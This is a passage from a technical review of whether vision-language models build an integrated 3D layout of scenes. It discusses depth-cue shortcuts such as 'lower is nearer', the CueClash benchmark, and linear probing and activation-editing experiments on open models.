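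Photographs seldom show whether a model relies on the "lower is nearer" rule. According to *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (2026), the rule alone correctly answers 85.3% of the depth questions in CV-Bench. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore uses scenes in which height in the picture or apparent size would lead to the wrong answer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) comes close to the lamp case by putting rendered objects on pedestals. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each got 15 or 16 of the 16 questions right where height in the picture was misleading, so they don't always follow the rule. Yet on CV-Bench, 60–82% of their depth errors were on the 15% of photographs in which the lower object is farther away.

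Two cameras photograph the table from opposite sides, each 2 m from its centre and level with the objects. From the first camera, the mug is 0.3 m to the left and 1.8 m ahead, and the bowl is 0.3 m to the right and 2.2 m ahead. From the second, the mug is 0.3 m to the right and 2.2 m ahead, and the bowl is 0.3 m to the left and 1.8 m ahead. In coordinates fixed to the table, the mug is at $(-0.3, -0.2)$ and the bowl at $(0.3, 0.2)$ in both views, 0.72 m apart.

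*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a landscape from a new direction, using a task based on the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to assess spatial memory. A model sees a landscape with four peaks, then picks it out from four candidates shown from another direction and in different colours and light. GPT-5.6 Luna was right on every trial when the direction stayed the same, but on 31% when it changed by at least 45°. On those trials, a human observer scored 82%, and chance is 25%. Across sixteen models, accuracy was lowest at 135° (15%) and rose to 23% at 180°. Frey suggests that the models compare the candidates with a mirror image of the original scene. This would sometimes help at 180°, where left and right are reversed as in a mirror image, but not always, because near and far are reversed too.

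Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy after rotation rose from 39% to 85% when the wrong candidates differed more from the right one. Frey concludes that the model has a low-resolution allocentric map. But the improvement might also come from a simple feature that rotation doesn't change, such as two peaks standing close together. And when the candidates were similar, the models' wrong choices were spread almost evenly over the nearest, middle and farthest layouts, whereas a model with a coarse map should mostly choose the nearest.

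Finally, suppose a cereal box blocks the second camera's view of the mug. The mug then does not appear in the second photograph, and the only depth the photograph gives in that direction is the box's. To say where the mug is, the model has to combine the mug's position in the first photograph with the change of viewpoint.

| Description | Hanging lamp | Table from opposite sides | Mug hidden in the second photograph |
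|---|---|---|---|
| Places on the image grid | Height misleads about depth | Left and right reverse | No entry for the mug |
| Depth of visible surfaces | Correct | Two depth maps with no link between them | Depth of the box only |
| Positions relative to the camera | Correct | Positions differ between the photographs | Available if the model converts the earlier position |
| Allocentric layout | Correct | Unchanged | Retained |

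### Whether integration requires all four

Integration requires one description of the scene that stays the same when the viewpoint changes and that the model uses for different kinds of question. The model doesn't have to store all four descriptions. If it represents an allocentric layout and the camera's position and orientation, it can work out where an object is relative to the camera and where it appears in the picture when a question requires them. It doesn't need a depth for every visible surface to answer questions about where objects are. The fixed frame can be the table or the first camera's viewpoint, as long as the model places everything in both photographs relative to it.

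Having all four would not be enough if the model computed each one separately and nothing kept them consistent. Dan asked the same three models to draw rendered scenes from above. Their maps preserved most of the depth order but shortened depth relative to width. The models also answered questions about whether an object would fit through a gap, where widths in the picture were misleading. Errors in a model's maps correlated only weakly with errors in these answers (−0.18 to 0.23). Dan suggests that the maps and the answers may be separate outputs that both rely on the picture.

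A model can also answer correctly without an integrated representation. In Dan's randomly arranged scenes, simple measurements in the picture were enough to correctly judge 82–99% of statements about whether one object is taller than another, touches another, is between two others or fits through a gap. Training on a spatial task doesn't guarantee that a model forms a map, either. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found a clear coordinate map in one model trained on grid worlds, while others still relied on the direction words in the sequence.

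Wrong answers are inconclusive too. Qwen3-VL-4B judged only 53% of Dan's true-or-false statements correctly when the prompt listed the objects' ground coordinates. If it can't use coordinates given in words, its errors on pictures are weak evidence that it doesn't represent the layout.

### The argument from internal states

Since answers alone can't settle the question, the case for an integrated representation has to rest on the model's internal states. It needs four premises:

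1. Researchers can read objects' positions in space from those states more accurately than image cues predict them.
2. The code for a position agrees across viewpoints.
3. The code includes objects that are out of view.
4. One edit to the code changes the answers to several different questions consistently.

Each premise alone could have a simpler explanation, but if all four hold for the same code, the results are hard to explain without a shared description of the scene.

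### Reading positions beyond image cues

A probe may recover depth by learning that objects low in the picture are near. This problem arose in early searches for 3D structure in vision encoders. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict depth at every pixel from the encoders' frozen features. DINOv2's features gave detailed depth maps, down to the legs of a chair. CLIP's gave blurry ones that seemed to reflect little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close", which would not help predict the depth of a hanging lamp. *ImageNet3D* (2024) also ranked DINOv2 first when probing for object orientation.

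A probe of the language model's states in a VLM has to be compared with the best decoder that uses image measurements alone. Dan's depth probe of Qwen3-VL-4B does not clearly outperform such a decoder. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for a latent 3D map and finds that true 3D position is only partly recoverable.

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, shows how a probe can pass the usual test on 2D cues alone. Ding tests whether vision models represent the direction $\alpha$ from which a camera views two objects. Each rendered scene has a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts the camera's zoom and aim to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. This means $\alpha$ can't be read from the spheres' positions in the image, but their apparent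 sizes, shadows and shading still change, as does the pattern of the floor.

Ding averaged each model's activations in a small square on each sphere and fitted a linear readout to predict $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. As a baseline, a small neural network predicted the same values from measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. The training cameras followed six circles through the two objects, and the test cameras followed four ellipses in held-out scenes. Some parts of the ellipses are close to a training camera, and others are well outside the range the training cameras cover. The table gives the average error in degrees, where random guessing gives 90°.

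| Source of the prediction | Training paths | New paths, within coverage | New paths, outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| MAE | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Sphere and shadow measurements, neural network | 3.6 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
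| Sphere measurements, linear | 11.1 | 9.3 | 101.6 |

When the test cameras fall within the range of the training cameras, a neural network that uses only image measurements is as accurate as the readouts from the models. Outside that range, this baseline's error is 63.4°, while the errors for seven of the eight models stay between 6° and 9°. If Ding had tested only within the training range, as is usual, a good score would not have shown whether a model represents direction.

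This is good evidence that those seven models encode more than the baseline's measurements, but weaker evidence that they encode direction as a property of 3D space. The baseline omits shading and floor texture, and a decoder that included them might also work outside coverage. Every test view outside coverage also had a camera elevation that did not occur near its direction in training, so the results don't separate the effects of elevation and coverage. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, the error outside coverage rose to 67.8° for PixArt-α and 54.6° for DINOv2. The top of a cylinder is a cue to direction on the training paths, but its appearance also changes with elevation.

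Ding also fitted one plane in activation space for all the scenes:

$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the activation minus its average along the camera's path, and the matrix $W$ is the same for every scene. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to the difference between the two spheres' activations explained 71% of the variation in new scenes. A plane fitted to either sphere alone explained 5%, so the code depends on comparing the two. With scanned household objects in realistic lighting, no model had a plane that worked across scenes. Individual pairs of objects still had their own planes, but readouts fitted to a single pair failed outside the range of the data they were fitted to.

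The first four models in the table generate images and the other four are vision encoders, so none of the eight is a VLM's language model. VLMs use encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, so information about viewing direction may be available to their language models, but Ding doesn't test whether it passes through the projector or affects an answer. Viewing direction is also only one part of the geometry that links a picture to a layout. To support the first premise for a VLM, researchers would have to repeat the coverage test on object positions in the language model. The test would need a baseline that has all the visible cues, and the cameras' elevation would have to vary independently of coverage.

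### Agreement across viewpoints

El Banani and colleagues also tested encoders on pairs of views, by checking whether patches that show the same point in space have the most similar features. Matching was accurate for small changes of viewpoint but quickly got worse for larger ones. With chairs seen from different angles, Stable Diffusion confused related parts, such as one leg with another, apparently because its features combined the type of part with the side of the picture it was on. El Banani and colleagues call the features "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". Encoders that did well on depth also tended to do well on surface orientation, but depth performance was much worse at predicting matching across large changes of viewpoint. A good depth map is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents a scene's layout independently of viewpoint. For video models, *How Much 3D Do Video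 Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) argues that neither depth nor agreement between views is necessarily the best measure, and probes for 3D properties directly.

Even if a probe recovered the same table coordinates from both photographs, the agreement could come from the probe rather than the model. A probe trained on pictures from both sides of many tables might learn a separate conversion for each side. A fairer test would fit the probe to some viewpoints and apply it, unchanged, to viewpoints far outside their range. The test set should also include mirror-image layouts. A layout and its mirror image have the same distances between objects, but in general no change of viewpoint turns one into the other, so testing both would reveal a code that records only distances or treats reflections as rotations.

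### Objects out of view

A VLM that receives two photographs keeps the visual tokens of both. If a mug is visible in the first photograph but hidden behind a cereal box in the second, the model can still use the tokens from the first to locate it. A correct answer about the mug's location therefore doesn't establish that the model added the mug to an integrated representation of the scene.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, developed a more direct test for V-JEPA 2, a video model with no language model. Its predictor fills in the features of hidden regions. They made pairs of clips that differ only inside a hidden region, where a moving ball either continues or has vanished, and checked which clip the prediction resembled more. In one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball went out of view, but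 in none about 0.3 seconds later. A trace of the ball remained but was too weak to decide the comparison. The same version scores 84.2% on IntPhys-2019, a test of intuitive physics, so a good benchmark score doesn't require the predictor to keep track of a hidden moving object.

A probe could read what was inside a closed box from the encoder's features for 3.5 seconds after it closed, but the predictor's output for the same region almost never contained the ball. Finding the mug somewhere in a VLM's activations would also be too weak a test. Researchers could search the second photograph's visual tokens for the mug's position relative to the second camera, and compare the result with cases where there was never a mug. They could then move the mug to the left in the first photograph only. If the model has converted the mug's position to the new viewpoint, the position they read from those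 tokens should move to the right.

### One edit and several answers

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) finds that in text-only language models, the spatial features for relations, orientation and coordinates overlap little, which gives some reason to doubt that one code serves every spatial task. If editing a model's activations changes its answers to several kinds of spatial question, that is evidence against separate codes, but it can mislead. Edits with Kang and colleagues' spatial IDs had this effect, but a flat map of the picture is enough to explain all of these changes. An edit in an early layer is even less informative because, like changing the photograph, it would change every later code even if the model kept those codes separate.

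Dan's edits show how hard it is to isolate depth. Dan swapped the encoded depths of two objects in Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, using edits four times the natural size. This reversed 6.7–8.8% of answers about which object was closer, compared with 2.1–2.9% for random edits. However, depth and height in the picture were strongly correlated in these scenes, so the edits may have changed either one.

When Ding removed the viewing-direction plane at one layer of PixArt-α, the error of direction readouts at the next layer rose from about 7° to 37°, so the plane carries information that later layers receive. But when Ding set the plane to a new direction while the model regenerated a picture, the viewpoint turned by at most 7° instead of the requested 90° or 180°. The edit also changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture.

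A better experiment would edit an object's encoded depth while leaving its place in the picture alone, at a layer where positions in space are already readable. In the table scene, for instance, the edit could move the mug along the first camera's line of sight from 1.8 m to 2.7 m away. Because the camera is level with the objects, the mug's place in the first photograph would stay the same. The answers should then change as follows:

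| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mug left of the bowl in the first photograph? | Yes | Yes |
| Which object is nearer to the first camera? | Mug | Bowl |
| Which object is nearer to the second camera? | Bowl | Mug |
| How far apart are they? | 0.72 m | 0.90 m |

If the edit changed only a depth code tied to the first photograph, the model's answer about the first camera would change but its answer about the second would not. If the edit actually acted on the image grid, it would tend to change the left–right answer, which should stay the same. It would be strong evidence that the model uses one layout for all four questions if the full pattern appeared across many scenes but not after random edits of the same size.

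## Depth in a single image

A photograph doesn't record distance, so a model can only infer depth from cues in the image. In ordinary photographs, a few simple cues usually give the right answer.

### Height, size and occlusion

As described earlier, nearer objects on the floor appear lower in the picture. They also tend to look larger, because an object of real height $S$ at depth $Z$ appears $h$ pixels tall:

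$$h = \frac{fS}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Occlusion is another cue, because an object that hides part of something else must be in front of the part it hides.

All three can fail in the same living room. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the floor and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A sofa stands on a rug, and a mug sits on a shelf closer to the camera.

| Object | Distance | Lowest point, below the horizon | Height in the picture |
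|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, 0.1 m tall, on a shelf 1.4 m high | 2 m | 50 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Sofa, 0.9 m tall | 4 m | 375 pixels | 225 pixels |
| Front edge of the rug | 2.5 m | 600 pixels | – |

The mug is nearer than the sofa, but the sofa is lower in the picture and larger. Occlusion doesn't show which of the two is nearer, because they don't overlap. It is also misleading for the sofa and the rug. The sofa appears to be in front because it hides the back of the rug, but the rug's front edge is nearer to the camera than the sofa is.

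Knowing the real sizes of things helps, because the formula can be rearranged to $Z = fS/h$, which puts the mug at 2 m and the sofa at 4 m. Even without the focal length, comparing their ratios of real to apparent size shows that the sofa is twice as far away. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tests familiar size and seven other cues, including shadows, texture and focus. It reports that VLMs order objects by depth better whenever height in the picture or relative size is available.

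Vertical position in the image is a more reliable cue to depth than size. In a pool of real photographs, *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* finds that the lower of two objects is nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger is nearer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

### "Above" and "front" in LLaVA

Kang and colleagues suspected that a model whose spatial IDs form a flat grid would have to use that grid to answer questions about depth. They tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B by steering object words with spatial IDs from different rows of the picture. The IDs that made "above" more likely and "below" less likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely.

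The researchers then projected the embeddings of the four words onto the spatial axes. According to the figure caption, the projections of "above" and "front" are nearly identical, as are those of "below" and "behind". One sentence in the text pairs "above" with "behind" instead, but this is probably a slip, because it conflicts with both the caption and the steering result.

In ordinary photographs of a floor or a street, the higher of two objects is usually the farther one, so a model that had learned this height cue should link "above" with "behind". LLaVA's reported link is the opposite, so it can't come from simply applying the cue. Kang and colleagues mention biases in the training data and weaknesses of the architecture as possible causes, but they don't test either. The edits could also be responsible, because they are much longer than the activations they change, and edits that large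 might favour one word of each pair for reasons unrelated to depth. If the link is real, LLaVA should make more front–behind errors when the farther object is higher than when it is lower, which would be easy to check.

The result shows that LLaVA's vertical code affects its answers about depth. LLaVA may still have a separate depth code, which the method couldn't have found because the IDs come from synthetic pictures in which the pasted-in objects have a position but no definite distance. The result also provides little evidence about other VLMs.

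Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, find that vision-language models associate being higher in the picture with being farther away, as photographs would predict. They studied models from the Molmo, NVILA and Qwen families, and compared accuracy on questions where the farther object is higher in the picture with accuracy on questions where it is lower. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about real scenes, the farther object is higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and lower in 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

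More training on spatial questions doesn't reliably remove the bias. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2 million examples raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% where the height cue was right, but lowered it from 32.6% to 24.0% where the cue was wrong. In NVILA-Lite-2B, the same amount of training raised both accuracies and slightly narrowed the gap between them.

Real photographs differ in many ways besides height, so Min and colleagues also rendered a corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. An object can move between these surfaces without changing its depth, which makes height uninformative about depth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. This is good evidence that the model treats higher objects as farther away.

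### CueClash

Judging which of two objects is nearer requires only their order in depth. Dan built CueClash to test relations that also depend on real sizes and distances. Its rendered scenes contain four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. Each object has its own colour. Sizes are independent of shape, so a model can't use familiar size as a cue. The model sees a scene and judges whether a statement about it is true.

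| Relation | What makes it true | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | One object is nearer to the camera | It covers more pixels |
| Taller | One object has the greater real height | It is taller in pixels |
| Touching | The surfaces meet | The visible outlines are within 3 pixels |
| Between | One object is near the line joining two others on the ground | It is near that line in the picture |
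| Fits | A gap is wider than an object | The gap is wider in pixels |

For each relation, the cue gives the right answer for exactly half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A model that relied only on the cue would therefore score 50%. Dan's main measure is the shortcut gap:

$$g = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue right}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue wrong})$$

In one scene, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were asked whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because the cube is much nearer to the camera. On the ground, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits. All three models said it wouldn't, but they answered correctly when they were also given a map of the scene from above.

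The table gives results for 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cue right | 96.3% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy, cue wrong | 75.0% | 61.0% | 69.3% |
| Gap, all relations | 21.3 points | 35.0 points | 24.7 points |
| Gap, "fits", picture only | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Gap, "fits", picture with pixel measurements and camera depths | 10 | 17 | 20 |
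| Gap, "fits", ground coordinates only | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Other factors explain part of the overall gap. Whenever the cue is wrong about two touching objects, a third object hides the point of contact, so the picture may not contain enough information to tell whether they touch. The false "between" statements with a misleading cue are also closer to the borderline than the others. Without the touching and "between" relations, the gaps fall to 11.7, 27.2 and 20.6 points.

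The "fits" statements give the clearest evidence, because the gap remains after a statistical adjustment for measured difficulty. The adjusted gap is 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini. GPT-5.5 was right on only 33% of the "fits" statements with a misleading cue, which is worse than guessing. With high reasoning effort, it was right on 57%, and Opus 5.5's gap fell from 32 to 10 points.

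The "closer" relation shows almost no gap. Every object stands on the floor and the camera looks down, so the nearer object is lower in the image in all 480 "closer" statements. Dan therefore couldn't balance the statements on height, and instead balanced them on the number of pixels an object covers. The near-zero gap means that the frontier models don't judge distance by pixel area, but they may still judge it by height in the image.

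### The step from picture to layout

When given ground coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, the three models judged 99–100% of statements correctly. They can therefore do the geometry, and most of their errors must arise earlier, when they work out the layout from the picture. The "fits" results support this, since supplying measurements and depths as text removed most of that gap.

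Judging whether an object fits a gap takes two different skills. If the object is too wide but looks narrower than the gap because it is farther away, the model has to scale widths by distance. If the object would fit but looks too wide, it is usually because the gap runs away from the camera and perspective shortens it, so the model has to correct for that shortening. Dan wrote a simple program that scales widths by distance but ignores the shortening. It was right on 93% of the medium statements of the first kind and 3% of the second.

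| | Too wide, but looks narrow enough | Fits, but looks too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Program that scales widths by distance | 93% | 3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 57% |

Opus 5.5 mostly handles distance scaling but has more trouble with shortened gaps. GPT-5.5 does badly at both, which is what would happen if it mainly compared widths in the picture. Each percentage is based on only 30 statements, so small differences mean little.

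Dan also measured how far the models' maps of the scenes depart from the picture. Let $m$ be the depth of a map relative to its width, where 1 means undistorted. Let $c$ be the same ratio for a map that simply copies positions from the picture. The share of the distortion that the model has undone is

$$\frac{\ln(m/c)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

which is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout. On the medium scenes, copying the picture gives $c = 0.61$. GPT-5.5's maps have the same typical ratio and an index of about 0, while Opus 5.5's have a ratio of 0.83 and an index of 0.60. By Dan's reading of earlier experiments, people judging the shapes of objects on the ground with one eye score about 0.5. Partial correction is therefore not peculiar to machines, although the human figure comes from real scenes and not from these pictures.

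On the medium scenes, Gemini's maps look like copies of the picture, with a ratio of 0.63. On harder scenes, where the camera is lower and the picture compresses depth to 0.30, their ratio is 0.47. Dan's analysis of both sets suggests that Gemini corrects about as much of the perspective distortion as Opus 5.5 does but then shrinks all depths by a further constant factor, a difference that a single score would not show.

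The same tendency appears in photographs, though with fewer errors. On CV-Bench's depth questions, the three models were right 95–98% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 22 points when the object lower in the picture was the farther one. In a harder task, the models had to choose which of two objects is closer to a third. The object that looks closer in the picture is the right answer 80.2% of the time. When it wasn't, accuracy fell by 19 points for Opus 5.5, 28 for Gemini and 48 for GPT-5.5. The photographs where the cue is misleading may also be harder for other reasons, so these differences are upper limits on the cue's influence.

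### Reading depth inside an open model

Researchers can't inspect the internal states of the three frontier models, so Dan used Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each object, Dan averaged the vectors of the visual tokens that cover it and fitted a linear probe to predict its depth relative to the other objects in the scene. The fit used 7,002 objects, with separate scenes for training and testing. For comparison, Dan trained other predictors using only exact measurements of the picture, such as each object's outline, area and position.

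| Source of the depth estimate | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, on entry to the language model | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, layer 16 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, on entry to the language model | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 28 | 0.89 |
| Picture measurements, linear fit with squares and products | 0.87 |
| Picture measurements of all objects, nonlinear decision trees | 0.95 |

Probes can read depth accurately from both models, and in the 4B most of it is readable before the language model does any processing. But predicting depth from measurements of the picture alone works nearly as well or better, depending on how flexible the predictor is. This is unsurprising, because depth in these scenes has a correlation of −0.94 with an object's row in the picture. Layer 16 also encodes the objects' positions in the picture almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98–0.99), so a probe could get much of its depth estimate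 from those positions.

The layout decoded by the probe looks far more accurate than the maps the models draw. For the 4B model, the decoded layout's depth-to-width ratio is 1.01 times the true ratio. In the maps the models draw, it is only 0.25 times the true ratio for the 4B model and 0.31 times for the 8B model. The 8B model's maps also reverse depth in 98% of cases, placing far objects where near ones should be.

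Apart from the reversed direction, the 8B model's maps put the objects in nearly the right depth order, with a typical rank correlation of −0.89. The model seems to have copied the image's row numbers into the map. Row numbers increase downwards, towards the nearer objects, whereas the prompt asked for a coordinate that increases away from the camera. The 4B model reversed depth in 57% of its maps, and many of them placed the objects at nearly the same depth.

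The comparison also favors the probe. Dan fitted it to thousands of true positions, which fixes its direction and scale, while the models had to draw a map from one instruction. Even the linear predictor that used only picture measurements produced a layout with undistorted proportions. The contrast therefore shows that information in the models' states doesn't reach their maps, but not that the states contain an accurate map.

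### Does the model work out depth, or does the probe?

These results could mean that the model represents depth but uses it poorly when answering. They could also mean that the model represents only two-dimensional cues, and the probe combines them into a depth estimate that the model never forms. Any depth estimate from a single image must come from such cues, so the two interpretations differ over whether the model or the probe combines them.

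Dan's results favour something in between. The linear probe at layer 16 does better than the predictor that uses squares and products of the measurements, so the model has probably done some of the combining itself. The probe also does better on unfamiliar camera angles. When Dan trained on scenes viewed from above and tested on scenes viewed from lower down, the 4B probe's $R^2$ was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the predictor. However, the decision trees scored 0.95 in the main test, so nothing in that test requires information beyond ordinary measurements of the picture.

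The scenes in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* provide a stronger test, because the probe there can't rely on height or size alone. The researchers trained it on rendered scenes in which the nearer object is equally likely to be higher or lower, and larger or smaller. They averaged the visual tokens over each of the two objects to get $c_A$ and $c_B$, and found a direction $v$ for which the sign of

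$$z = v^\top(c_A - c_B)$$

indicates which object is nearer. They then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes where height gives the wrong answer. The probe was right on 99.0% of them and the model on only 42.8%. A weighted sum of height and size could hardly have produced this result, so it is good evidence that the model has information about depth order that its answers fail to reflect.

The probe could still depend on other cues, such as shadows, or on which kinds of object tend to be near. To test the second possibility, the researchers replaced the photographs with a plain grey image but kept the question and object positions the same. On photographs where height is a misleading cue, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%. The probe also did equally well on combinations of objects it hadn't seen in training. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) uses a similar check, removing the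 image to test whether a probe's success depends on it. These controls make it unlikely that the probe relies on the typical distances of familiar objects, but they can't rule out shadows or texture, because the grey image removes those too.

The researchers next amplified the model's own depth signal. They used $v$ to estimate which object was nearer, without using the test objects' true depths. They then moved that object's visual tokens further along $v$ and the other object's tokens the opposite way. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

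| Model | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |

Editing along the direction clearly affects the answers of Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision. This does not show that the unedited models use the direction, and some of the gain comes from the trained probe, which chooses which object to push forward. The small effects in the other two models also suggest that a readable depth signal can have little influence on the answer. Even so, the first reading is better supported for depth order in the Qwen models. The evidence for a full layout is much weaker, because Dan's probe gives no more than careful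 measurement of the picture would.

Another result from Dan shows how easily a probe can give a false impression that a model has unused knowledge. At the last token of the prompt, a probe of the 4B model correctly judged 65.8% of the misleading statements outside the "closer" relation, while the model's answers were right on 51.0%. But a program trained on picture measurements, with no access to the model, scored 65.2%. When Dan trained the probe only on statements with a reliable cue, its advantage over the model's answers shrank from 15 points to 3.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

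The models may also use depth differently from left and right when they answer. In the 4B, the tokens that name an object in the statement encode its depth with an $R^2$ of 0.88 at layer 20. But when Dan swapped the depths encoded at the two objects' names, neither model's answers moved in the intended direction. The same swap in the visual tokens had a small effect, described earlier, which appeared at layers 8 and 12 and was gone by layer 20. By contrast, editing spatial IDs at the object words does change left–right answers. This difference might be real, or the edits at the names might have been too disruptive, because Dan fitted the depth direction at the last token of each name but added it to every token in the name.

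## Scene layout across several views

If a VLM has an integrated layout of a scene, an object should keep the same position in that layout across views. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Haoming Wang and Wei Gao claim that VLMs already hold such a layout. They report that two VLMs contain a latent map of 3D scenes, obscured by much stronger signals for colour and shape. Nobody seems to have published a replication or critique, so the objections below are inferences from the paper's methods and figures unless another source is named.

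### Synthetic videos and raw probes

Wang and Gao generated 1,000 scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and three sizes, placed at random on a flat floor. The main text reports 6 to 12 objects per scene, but the appendix reports 3 to 8. A virtual camera recorded 16 frames of each scene, apparently while moving in a half-circle around the objects with random drift and roll.

The researchers ran the videos through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They used the renderer's exact outlines to find the visual tokens that cover an object in each frame, averaged those tokens, and then averaged the result over all the frames:

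$$h^{(o)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\sum_p c_{p,t}\, h_{p,t}}{\sum_p c_{p,t}}$$

Here $h_{p,t}$ is the activation at patch $p$ in time step $t$, and $c_{p,t}$ is the share of the patch that the object covers. This gives each object in a scene one vector per layer. The table shows what simple probes could decode from these vectors at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Property | Measure | Result |
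|---|---|---|
| Shape | Accuracy | 1.00 |
| Colour | Accuracy (chance is 0.125) | 0.51 |
| x-coordinate | $R^2$ | −0.09 |
| z-coordinate | $R^2$ | 0.28 |
| Distances between objects | Rank correlation | 0.01 |

For the last row, the researchers computed the similarity between each pair of objects' vectors and correlated it with how close the objects are in space. They also estimated the share of the total variation in the vectors that each property explains. Seven directions for colour accounted for 11.86%, one direction for shape accounted for 0.88%, and three directions for position accounted for 0.085%. At layer 18 of InternVL3-8B, colour accounted for 1.54% and position for 0.066%.

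Wang and Gao conclude that the models represent position only weakly, and they attribute the result for z to depth cues. But z in these scenes is the height of an object's centre. Every object rests on the floor, so z equals the object's radius, and a probe that recovers z has recovered the object's size. The paper gives no result for y, the other direction on the floor, so the raw coordinate probes tested only one horizontal direction.

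The failure to read x is also hard to interpret, because nothing in the videos marks which way the x-axis points. If the camera starts from a different side in each scene (the paper doesn't say), even a perfect map would not reveal x. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-3D* that 3D scenes have no universal reference frame, so similar objects can have entirely different coordinates in different scans. *MultiView-Bench* (2026), a test of how well VLMs combine views, removes the ambiguity by drawing the axes in the scene as red, green and blue rods.

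Overfitting is another possible cause. With 3 to 8 objects per scene, the probe was trained on roughly 4,400 objects and had almost as many weights to fit, since each vector has close to 4,000 entries. A negative $R^2$ means the probe did worse on new scenes than always predicting the average, which often happens when a probe has too many weights for its data. Overfitting may also make the 0.085% unreliable, because the position directions come from a similar regression.

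### Removing colour and shape

To uncover the map, Wang and Gao assume that an object's vector is a sum of a part for its identity, a part for its place and a remainder:

$$h^{(o)} = u_{\text{id}}(o) + u_{\text{place}}(x_o) + \varepsilon$$

They average the vectors of one kind of object, such as red cubes, over many random placements, as Kang and colleagues did for spatial IDs. This averages out the part of each vector that represents place and leaves the part that represents identity. Eight colours and three shapes give 24 averages.

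Where the spatial-ID method subtracts the averages, Wang and Gao find the 23 main directions in which the averages differ, make them the columns of a matrix $B$, and delete everything that lies along them:

$$\tilde h = h - BB^\top h$$

A simple example has three cubes in a row, at positions 0, 1 and 3. Each vector has two entries, the first depending on colour and the second on position. Positions in the full set of scenes run from −4 to 4, so they average to zero.

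| Object | Place | Raw vector | Average over all scenes | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue cube | 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Green cube | 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

The averages differ only in the first entry, so the projection deletes that entry and keeps the information about place. In a real model, it would also delete any of that information that lay along the colour and shape directions.

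At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the projection raised the correlation with distances from 0.01 to 0.61. It also lowered the colour probe's accuracy to 0.13, about chance. Removing only the four strongest directions gave a correlation of 0.31.

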